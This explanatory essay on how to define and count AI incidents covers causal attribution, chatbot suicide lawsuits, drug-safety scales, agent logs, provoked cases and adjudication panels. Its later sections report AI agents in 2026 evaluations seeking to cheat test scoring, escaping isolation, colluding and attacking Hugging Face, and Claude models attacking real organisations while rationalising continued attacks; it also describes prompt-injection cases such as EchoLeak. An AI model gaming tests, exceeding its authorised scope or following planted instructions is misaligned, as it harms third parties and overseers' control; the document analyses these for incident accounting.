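Nobody can tell the 20 deaths from the other 100. An editor who asks of each death whether the chatbot more likely than not caused it will answer no 120 times and record no incidents, although about one death in six was due to the chatbot. The probability that the chatbot caused a given death rises to 33% at a relative risk of 1.5 and reaches 50% only at 2. Some courts have made this threshold a rule. According to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025), a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" from plaintiffs who blamed breast implants for their illnesses.

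Epidemiologists object to this use of the formula because it gives the exact probability only if the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise comparable and the exposure never protects anyone. If the groups are comparable but some people benefit, the formula gives a minimum. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that treating the formula's result as the exact probability is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and that precedents and legislation now contain the same error.

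The true probability can be higher because an exposure can help some people and hurt others. Suppose half of the million users are adults and half are teenagers, and each half would have had 50 suicides without the chatbot. The chatbot prevents many adult suicides, reducing them to 10, but teenage suicides rise to 110. The total is still 120 and the overall relative risk is still 1.2, but the relative risk among teenagers is 2.2. The chatbot caused at least 60 of the 110 teenage deaths, or 55%, so a teenager's case now meets the "more likely than not" standard. Zhang and colleagues construct a more extreme example, in which an exposure lowers the overall risk by almost half yet causes at least 60% of the cases among exposed people.

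Höfler notes that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. A study that compares totals at the end of the year will miss outcomes that the exposure brought forward within that year. If 30 of the other 100 users who died would have died later in the same year without the chatbot, then the chatbot contributed to 50 of the 120 deaths, or 42%, but the relative risk is still 1.2. *Causality and Association* (2007) cites Greenland and Robins's point that such accelerated outcomes bias the relative risk in the defendant's favour.

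A relative risk below 2 therefore does not show that an individual case probably had another cause, as *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) also stresses. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, treats the formula as a lower bound to weigh alongside the other evidence. This rule is sensible for incident definitions too. A doubled risk can be enough to count a case if the studies are good and the person resembles the people studied, but a smaller increase should not be enough to reject one.

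This still leaves the 20 deaths uncounted when there is no further evidence about individuals. AIID would probably file a study of them as an issue rather than an incident. A drafter who wants to count them needs a separate category for population harm, with its own threshold, such as a credible estimate of at least ten additional deaths in a year. The entry would give the estimated number of victims without naming them.

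### The dispute over chatbots and self-harm

The lawsuits over suicides are mostly disputes about the but-for question. The parents of a 16-year-old boy filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

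Court cases may not establish whether an AI system caused a harm. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. A settlement ends a case without a finding on cause, so a definition that requires a court's finding might never count such deaths.

In an individual case, chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote, whether it encouraged the person or directed them to help, and whether the person later came back to its words. Medical records and accounts from relatives can show whether the person was already in danger. This evidence can make it more or less plausible that the chatbot affected the outcome, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the person had not used the chatbot. Even a shocking message is stronger evidence that the chatbot behaved badly than that it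 changed the outcome.

Population data could show whether suicide is more common among users than it would otherwise be, but such data are hard to get. People in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so users could have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots were harmless. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) had a milder form of this problem. In this four-week experiment with 981 people, heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the reverse.

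Suicide is also so rare that a moderate effect is very hard to detect. In the invented example, with a million people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 deaths or more, in either direction, nearly one time in five. A convincing study would need several million people, and someone would have to link developers' usage records to death records.

A definition can avoid the dispute by counting what the chatbot did instead of what happened to the user. The monitoring question from Mengesha and colleagues does this, and 12 AIID records matched it for 2025. Anyone with the transcript can judge whether a reply encouraged self-harm. However, this count doesn't measure injuries or deaths, and a chatbot with fewer bad replies might still do more harm if vulnerable people rely on it more.

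### Graded scales from drug safety

Drug safety assessors face a similar problem when a patient takes a medicine and then falls ill. They grade how likely it is that the medicine caused the illness, instead of answering yes or no. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, its partner in drug monitoring, use a scale called WHO-UMC. Its main grades are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, and two more cover cases that need further data and cases that nobody can assess. A case is "possible" if the timing fits but another illness or drug could also explain it. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient responded as expected to stopping the drug.

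The Naranjo scale assigns similar grades using ten scored questions. The questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, whether it came back when the patient took the drug again, and whether anything else could have caused it. A total of nine or more is "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

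Suppose somebody adapted these questions to a suicide after months of chatbot use. The case would gain two points because the harm followed the exposure, and would lose one if the person had a history of depression. It might gain a point if the person got worse as their use increased, and another if the logs counted as objective evidence. The questions about stopping and restarting can't apply after a death. The total is between one and three, so the case is "possible", as most such cases would be. A case could reach "probable" if a user's delusions faded when he stopped using the chatbot and returned when he started again.

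Scored questions can help raters agree. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) asked two physicians and four pharmacists to grade 63 suspected reactions. With only definitions of the grades, the raters agreed on 38% to 63% of cases, depending on the pair. When they later scored the same cases with the method's ten questions, they agreed on 83% to 92%.

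Agreement between scales is much worse. In *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria for causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, Belhekar, Taur and Munshi (2014) graded the same reactions on both scales and found agreement of 0.14, little better than chance. A definition that uses grades has to name the scale, because "probable" may mean different things in different databases.

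A forecasting question or a reporting duty still needs a cut-off. Counting only "probable" cases would leave out most suicides linked to chatbots, while counting "possible" ones too would include nearly every suicide that followed heavy use. An archive can avoid choosing a cut-off by publishing the number of cases at each grade, which also lets forecasters see how much their answer depends on the cut-off they use.

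### Evidence needed about AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a bank account, so investigators have more possible causes of harm to consider. Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable train ticket for a woman who wanted a refundable one. The receipt would look the same whether her instruction was unclear, the railway's website mislabelled the fare, a hidden instruction on a web page diverted the agent, or the agent overlooked the terms.

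*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that investigators need to tell such causes apart. Public incident databases generally contain none of these records.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts and the developer's standing instructions | Whether the agent did what people told it to do |
| Web pages, emails and other material that the agent received | Whether false information or a planted instruction misdirected it |
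| The agent's written reasoning, replies and actions, with timestamps | At which step the error arose |
| The exact version and settings, and a log of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| The tools' versions, permissions, errors and state before and after | Whether a tool failed or the agent misused it |

The written reasoning is useful but not decisive, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Running the agent again is a stronger test. Investigators could repeat the purchase 100 times with the same version, settings and inputs, then another 100 times with the hidden instruction removed. If the agent buys the wrong ticket in 90 of the first runs and two of the others, it probably would not have bought the wrong ticket but for the hidden instruction. Doctors and courts can't repeat events this way with people. Repeating them with an AI system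 requires developers to keep old versions and let investigators use them.

Logs may also be deleted before anyone knows about the harm. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers arrange for no storage. Thirty days is too short when a bad pension decision comes to light five years later, though it is enough for a problem with a train ticket. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem.

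Missing records can leave the cause unclear even after a company has fixed the fault. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the malicious instructions from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

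A definition should state how to classify a case when the logs are missing. If these cases count as "no incident", a company can keep its count low by keeping no logs. It is more accurate to grade them "unassessable", as WHO-UMC does for cases that nobody can assess. A regulator could go further and presume that the agent caused the harm unless the company produces the records.

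## Handling cases provoked by attackers, misusers or testers

Suppose the agent in the last example bought the wrong train ticket because a fraudster had hidden an instruction on a web page. The fraudster and the agent both pass the but-for test, because the loss would not have happened without the fraudster or if the agent had ignored the instruction. This is a provoked case because the fraudster deliberately caused the agent's mistake. Drafters disagree about whether to count such cases. Some prediction markets, for instance, exclude harm that a human instructed an AI to cause.

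### Four kinds of provoked case

People often describe provoked cases as "attacker-induced", but the phrase covers four situations that a definition may need to treat differently.

The most familiar case is misuse, in which somebody uses a working system to harm other people. The scammer who cloned a daughter's voice did this. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists a larger example, in which suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems and take personnel records.

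Manipulation is different because the system does something its owner never wanted. In one AIID record, a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok was supposed to make transfers, but a user of the social network X reportedly induced it to make an unwanted one of $200,000 in tokens.

Sometimes a person gets a forbidden output and does nothing with it. For example, a man might talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, read the answer and close his laptop.

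A tester may also provoke the behaviour to find a weakness before a criminal does. For example, Ezell and colleagues describe how EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to extract sensitive data. Whether somebody is a tester depends on whether they have permission, not on which tool they use. AIID also lists attackers who reportedly stole data from South Korean financial institutions with an AI tool made for security testing, which is plainly misuse.

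### AIID's rules for misuse, failure and security

In their guide for AIID editors, Atherton and McGregor suggest looking at an event through three lenses.

| Lens | What happens | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Somebody intentionally uses AI to cause harm or help cause it | A scammer uses a deepfake, even if the tool that made it worked as designed |
| Failure | A system does or omits something, contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations, and harm follows | A legal drafting tool invents a precedent that ends up in a court filing |
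| Security | An attacker exploits a vulnerability or unsafe permissions | Somebody manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of an account |

An event can fit more than one lens, and the choice of lens doesn't affect whether it counts as an incident. The trading bot example is a security case, but it is also a failure if the bot's owner could reasonably expect it not to give money away. By default, editors include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced".

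The guide is stricter about unexploited vulnerabilities, which it normally classes as issues. A vulnerability becomes an incident when attackers exploit it, when the system's unsafe powers lead to real unauthorised access or disclosure, or when a real target comes credibly close to harm. By this rule, EchoLeak is an issue if only testers have used it, and it would become an incident the first time an attacker used it to steal real data.

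A failed attack counts as near harm only if a real target entered a documented chain of events in which harm was credible, and something then prevented the harm, such as an outside intervention, a failed step or an independent circumstance. For example, it is near harm if a criminal's email makes a company's AI assistant gather confidential files and try to send them to him, but the transfer fails because his server is down. If the assistant's own filter deletes the email, it is a blocked attempt, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm.

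The phrase "failed step" is less clear. If the assistant tries to send the files but gets the address wrong, the system itself caused the failed step, while the guide's general rule on near harm requires something independent of the system. A drafter could avoid this problem by excluding only attacks that a safeguard stopped. The misaddressed attempt would then count, which seems right because luck saved the company.

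A forbidden output rarely qualifies as an incident by itself. The guide excludes model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use, and it counts a deepfake only once it has been used or distributed in the real world. The poison recipe is therefore not an incident if the man has not used it. This rule suits an archive, whose editors could not learn of most such conversations and can still open a record if he later poisons somebody. A developer has less reason to wait for harm, since it can see the conversation and fix the weakness. Its internal definition could count the output itself as an incident, as Mengesha and colleagues do for chatbot replies about self-harm.

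An attack on an AI company is not necessarily an AI incident. If thieves use a stolen password to copy the company's payroll records, no AI system has a role in the harm.

### Arguments for and against counting provoked cases

The main argument for counting provoked cases is that they harm people just as badly. A man who loses his savings to a scam that used a cloned voice is harmed even though the cloning software worked properly. A definition that excluded provoked cases would leave out all deepfake fraud, as well as the $200,000 trading bot case.

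Provoked cases can also show that a product is less robust than its owner promised. A bank that lets a chatbot move money knows that thieves will try to trick the chatbot. If they succeed, the chatbot is still faulty, even though the theft was an attack. Excluding attacks from the definition would also give companies a reason to blame an attacker whenever they could.

The argument against counting these cases is that the total then depends on how often criminals attack, as well as on how good the system is. Suppose criminals attack a banking assistant 1,000 times in one year and succeed in 10% of their attempts. The next year they attack 3,000 times and succeed in 5%. Thefts rise from 100 to 150, so anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the assistant had become worse, even though attacks now succeed half as often.

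This is a good objection to using the total as a measure of quality, but excluding the thefts would make the count zero in both years, which would hide both the improvement and the 50 extra victims. An engineer needs the success rate, so somebody has to record failed attempts. The bank's customers have more reason to care about the total.

A second objection, which applies mainly to misuse, is that if one company's software had blocked the cloning of the daughter's voice, the scammer might have used another company's. Under a but-for test, that one product might therefore not count as a cause. But the same reasoning would rule out every other product he could have chosen, even though the scam depended on voice cloning. The test should be applied to all such AI tools together, by considering what would have happened if the scammer had none of them. Some scams would still be doubtful cases,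 such as one in which the caller could have imitated the daughter himself.

Developers may also complain that counting provoked cases means blaming them for other people's crimes. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that "implicated" does not mean that a developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. That is a fair answer for someone who reads the record, but people who see only the number of incidents beside the developer's name in a newspaper will miss it.

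### A separate field for provocation

A definition can avoid much of the dispute over provoked cases by using harm to decide what counts as an incident and recording provocation in a separate field. Researchers can then count incidents with or without the provoked ones.

Ezell and colleagues' proposed framework for investigating agents supports this approach. If planted text on a web page makes an agent leak a user's data, they treat the text as a contextual factor and poor screening of inputs as a system factor. Both factors can explain the same leak, but the first suggests blocking pages known to carry malicious text, while the second suggests improving the screening. A form that made investigators choose between "attack" and "fault" would leave out one of these explanations.

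AIID's closest match to a provocation field is its "deployer" field, which covers anyone who ran the system or intentionally used it in the event, including attackers. For the trading bot, it lists both the X user and Bankr, the bot's operator. Tags such as "Cybercriminals" identify some attackers, but the field alone doesn't show who provoked whom.

Two questions would work better:

1. Did a person deliberately try to make the system do something harmful or forbidden? If so, was that person an outside attacker, a user or an authorised tester?
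2. Did that person intend the harm that occurred?

The answers are "a user" and "yes" for the voice clone, and "an outside attacker" and "yes" for the trading bot. The trading bot's attacker could also count as a user, since he talked to the bot through an ordinary public account. A drafter could settle this by reserving "user" for people who use a system to harm third parties, and "attacker" for those who use it to harm its owner or its other users.

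### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The second question matters most when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 11 and 13 July, around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and reached its production systems and private repositories.

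These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended weakness, and their written reasoning showed that they had identified the attack as out of scope.

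The test contributed to the agents' behaviour, a possibility the investigators also considered at OpenAI's request. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended weakness, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless describe the conduct as misaligned, which roughly means that the agents pursued ends their developer did not want. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or how training had produced the behaviour, so their report, though good evidence that the agents misbehaved, does not settle whether OpenAI was careless.

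Other organisations described the event from their own perspectives. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls it an intrusion and refers to a log of the attacker's actions with more than 17,000 entries. OpenAI (2026) calls it a "security incident during model evaluation". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as the developer and deployer, and OpenAI and Hugging Face as the two harmed parties.

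The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the event, and their machine-written explanations differ on its cause. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributes it to "malfunction and unauthorized use", *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) to "misuse and malfunction", and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) to "malfunction during testing". All three treat the breach as harm that actually occurred. People will probably also find it easier to agree that there was harm than to agree on a one-word label for its cause.

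### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure of its models' role on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own test records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July. In September, it disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names as Irregular. Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

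| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
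| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | First decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth by September |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as "closer to operational failures" because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it instead called the conduct misaligned and identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if it could cause harm.

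The change rested partly on reruns, in which researchers edited the evidence given to the models and restarted them from points in the original records. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped in the real case but continued in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

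These experiments are valuable for fixing the models, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether an incident occurred. Between July and September, the official explanation for the intrusions changed from a faulty test set-up to a faulty model, although the facts of the intrusions were the same. Under a definition that counted only misaligned conduct, the three cases would have become incidents six weeks after Anthropic announced them. Such investigations can also be slow. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating an agent's conduct and its causes could take weeks or months.

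A definition that relied on victims' complaints would have done worse. Axios reported that two of the affected organisations did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

### Deciding when a test becomes an incident

Each of these events began as a test, but it was an attack for the organisations whose systems the models entered. The test's isolation failed and, according to METR's and Anthropic's findings, so did the models' restraint. "Test result" is an adequate description only while the effects stay inside the test. AIID's exclusion has the same limit, and the OECD's definition expressly covers harm from developing AI as well as from using it.

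Whether an event affected a person or system outside the test is a better criterion than whether the model escaped, which gives the wrong answer in some cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had no barrier to break through. The better criterion also covers an AIID case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. A definition meant only to protect the public could exclude that case, since the company harmed only itself.

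For OpenAI's 2026 case and Anthropic's four, the answers in the provocation field are "an authorised tester" and "no", because the testers asked for hacking but did not intend this harm. A single yes-or-no field would have grouped these cases with voice-clone scams, and anyone who then removed provoked cases to study faulty systems would have lost some of the year's clearest examples. The second question lets researchers remove only the cases in which somebody intended the harm. They can also set aside all the test cases when estimating risks to ordinary customers, which would be reasonable for Anthropic's cases because the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic found that the safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three cases it studied.

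The trial also shows that the field should cover only provocation by people. At Hugging Face, agents received assignments from other agents and may have taken them as instructions. If the field covered provocation by agents too, hundreds of them would count as one another's attackers.

Often nobody knows whether a person provoked the incident, and a company may prefer to blame an unidentified attacker. Coders should answer "unknown" unless records or a credible source support a more definite answer, and researchers should publish the number of unprovoked incidents as a range. If 60 of 100 incidents were unprovoked, 25 were provoked and 15 are unknown, the range is 60 to 75.

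The field doesn't help forecasters, regulators and others who need a single answer, so they have to choose in advance which cases count. A sensible default is to count any event that harms someone outside the test, whoever provoked it, and to leave out behaviour that a tester sought and contained. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has a similar exception for deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

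An event should count as an incident even if the attack was unforeseeable, because an unforeseeable theft still harms its victim. Foreseeability helps determine whether the event also shows a lack of robustness, and the EU AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" draws on the same idea. People tend to judge foreseeability with hindsight, so the judgment should be based on what the company knew beforehand. In OpenAI's case, agents had gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and the company paused several evaluations in early July before starting the ExploitGym runs. Further attempts to get around the test's limits were foreseeable by then, though an attack on Hugging Face in particular may not have been. Anthropic had not anticipated the misconfiguration, but it could have predicted that a model told to attack would be dangerous if its target turned out to be real.

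In the table below, whether an event counts as an incident depends on who was harmed and whether the event extended beyond the test. Intent and foreseeability determine how to record it.

| Event | Who intended the harm? | Who was harmed? | Was the attack foreseeable? | Did it leave the test? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer clones a voice and takes a man's savings | The user | Another person | Yes | No test | Incident: misuse |
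| Somebody tricks a trading bot into giving away tokens | The attacker | The bot's owner or users | Yes | No test | Incident: security and failure |
| An attacker uses a wholly new technique on a well-defended assistant | The attacker | The assistant's owner or users | No | No test | Incident: security only |
| An assistant tries to send stolen files, but the criminal's server is down | The attacker | Nobody, narrowly | Yes | No test | Near miss, which AIID counts as an incident |
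| A chatbot explains how to make a poison and nothing follows | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Nobody | Yes | No test | Not an incident; the developer logs it |
| Red-teamers make an assistant leak dummy data | Nobody | Nobody | Yes | No | Issue |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No person | Hugging Face, OpenAI and others | In part | Yes | Incident: failure during a test |
| Claude models enter real organisations' systems | No person | Outside organisations | In part | Yes | Incidents: failures during tests |
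| An agent under test compromises its developer's own server | No person | The developer | Depends on earlier warnings | Yes | Incident, unless the definition protects only outsiders |

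## Choosing who decides: reasonable-person tests, panels and outside adjudicators

Somebody has to judge whether $40 is more than ordinary friction, or whether OpenAI could have foreseen its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because no wording can settle these questions by itself. The drafter has to decide who that adjudicator will be, whether a person, a panel or a public body, and what question to ask them.

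### The reasonable-person standard

Drafters often tell the adjudicator to ask what a reasonable person would think. The idea comes from negligence law, where a court decides whether somebody was careless by asking what an ordinarily careful person would have done in the same situation. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment. The court replied, in effect, that a standard that varied with each person's judgment would be too vague to serve as a rule.

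The test is objective in form because it doesn't depend on what the farmer himself believed. Judges are also not supposed to ask what they personally would have done. But the reasonable person is hypothetical, so a judge or jury has to decide what that person would do, and two juries may decide differently. If an incident definition covers "harm that a reasonable person would take seriously", neither a company's sincere belief that a loss is trivial nor a customer's outrage at a typing error settles whether the harm counts. The adjudicator still has a lot of discretion in cases between those extremes.

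A drafter can leave less room for disagreement by specifying who the reasonable person is and what they know. If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old that her friends secretly hate her, an ordinary adult might shrug it off, but an ordinary 13-year-old would not. The definition should also refer to common knowledge on the date of the event. A customer in 2022 could reasonably have been unaware that chatbots make things up, which is harder to believe of a customer in 2026.

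The drafter must also say whether the reasonable person is judging harm or fault. Either can occur without the other, as when a carefully built system injures someone. Most incident definitions are meant to identify harm, but adjudicators tend to return to judging fault when they see the word "reasonable", because that is how they have used it before.

Whether the adjudicator should know how things turned out depends largely on whether they are judging harm or fault. Harm has to be judged afterwards because it is part of the outcome, but fault should be judged without hindsight, which people find difficult. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex post ≠ ex ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who did not know the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought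 the city was negligent for not taking the precaution.

A narrowed test might read: "The harm counts if an ordinary person of the victim's age and circumstances, knowing everything in the file on the closing date, would make a formal complaint about it." Nobody needs to have actually complained. The verb largely determines how serious the harm must be. Many people would write to a railway about $40, so the ticket probably counts if the test says "make a formal complaint", but it wouldn't if the test said "go to court".

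### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The train ticket example closely resembles a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto and later one back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

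The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely than not:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The airline was negligent in giving it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In considering whether the airline had taken reasonable care, he noted that it had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable for much the same reasons. He awarded C$650.88 in damages,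 the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The ruling's only finding about fault is that this airline, on this evidence, did not take reasonable care. Rivers did not examine how the error arose, and Air Canada told him nothing about the kind of chatbot it used. *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, which is the second thing an AIID editor has to establish. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

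The ruling is more useful on harm, because it establishes that a wrong answer led a particular person to lose a particular sum and that the person was not foolish to believe it. The tribunal had no reason to decide whether the loss was serious, since it exists to compensate small losses. A definition would still have to set a threshold. The damages were worth about US$480 at the time, so they would meet a threshold of C$500 but not one of US$500. The ruling would also have missed a twelve-month deadline, since Rivers issued it fifteen months after the chat.

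### Who can adjudicate

Courts are one option for deciding what counts as an incident, but they are impractical for most definitions. The main candidates differ in what evidence they can see and what they stand to gain from the decision.

| Adjudicator | Independence and incentive | Access to evidence | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Poor; it gains from a low count | Best: logs, staff and old versions of the model | Cheap and fast |
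| The question's author | Usually no tie to the company, but may have a strong opinion or a bet | Public sources | Cheap; depends on the author's patience |
| Database editors | Good, though a database has some reason to include striking cases | Mostly news and court papers | Moderate, with backlogs |
| A named expert | Depends on the person's funding and public positions | Public sources and whatever people choose to share | Fairly cheap, if the expert is still willing when the time comes |
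| A standing panel | Good if members disclose their ties | As for the expert, unless companies agree to more | Expensive; weeks |
| A court or regulator | Strong, but many cases never reach one | Can compel a company to hand over records | Very expensive; months or years |
| A language model | No bank account, but its maker may have a stake | Whatever people give it to read | Almost free; minutes |

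The developer has the best evidence about a possible incident, but also the strongest incentive not to call it one. It therefore makes sense for the developer to supply the facts and for somebody else to apply the definition. The developer may supply very little, and a panel has no power to compel documents. But the panel can announce in advance that it will draw an adverse inference, meaning that it will assume any missing evidence would not have helped the developer. Rivers drew such an inference in Moffatt v. Air Canada. Moffatt said that an agent had quoted a fare of about $380 each way, and Air Canada, which knew its own fares, offered no evidence against it.

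Language models already do some of this work, including in the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker. Few alternatives are better for sorting thousands of news stories. For a disputed case, a drafter should name the exact model version and instructions, and keep a copy of the file the model reads, because a later version may give a different answer. It is also unwise to use a company's own model to decide whether that company's products caused an incident. Running the model five times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation, but the runs are not independent judgments because they share the same training and blind spots.

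### What a panel adds

A standing panel suits questions that need judgment and will come up repeatedly. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, calls such a panel a "resolution council". The council would use its own judgment to settle questions that no publication or dataset answers. One question on the list is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models. China probably won't publish the figure, so the council would make its best good-faith estimate.

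The proposal works less well when the evidence does not exist. According to the list itself, the council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters about how much extinction risk comes from a very large training run. Some incident questions have the same problem. A council can't find out whether a man who died would have lived without his chatbot, though it can decide whether a documented loss is serious.

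Where there is a right answer to find, a majority of several judges is more likely to find it than any one of them. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. A panel of three reaches the right majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 78%

Five judges reach 84% and seven reach 87%, so each extra pair adds less accuracy than the one before. Adding judges doesn't fix a bad definition, because the theorem also implies that larger panels do worse when each judge is usually wrong. If a badly worded definition misleads judges so much that each is right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of five 32%.

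Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Judges on an AI panel will often read the same few articles, some of which repeat a single original report. Suppose this report is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. If each judge is right 80% of the time when the report is sound and only 30% of the time when it is misleading, each judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

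| Panel | Errors fully independent | All judges rely on the same report |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 70% |
| Three judges | 78% | 76% |
| Five judges | 84% | 79% |
| A very large panel | Close to 100% | 80% |

Adding more judges never raises the panel's accuracy much above 80%, because the majority of a large panel will nearly always be wrong when the report misleads them. Shared views cause the same problem as shared sources. Five AI safety researchers may all lean towards calling an ambiguous event an incident, and five technology company lawyers may all lean the other way. Adding a sixth person to either group would barely improve its accuracy. Three people with different backgrounds, one of whom has read the original documents, are probably a better panel than seven people who follow the same news.

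The arithmetic has a more basic limit, because "right" may have no independent meaning. No fact settles whether $40 exceeds ordinary friction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) addresses a similar problem in forecasting with a method called reciprocal scoring. It proposes randomly assigning very accurate forecasters to separate teams and scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's median judgment. The teams then get feedback in days, even on questions that nobody can settle objectively.

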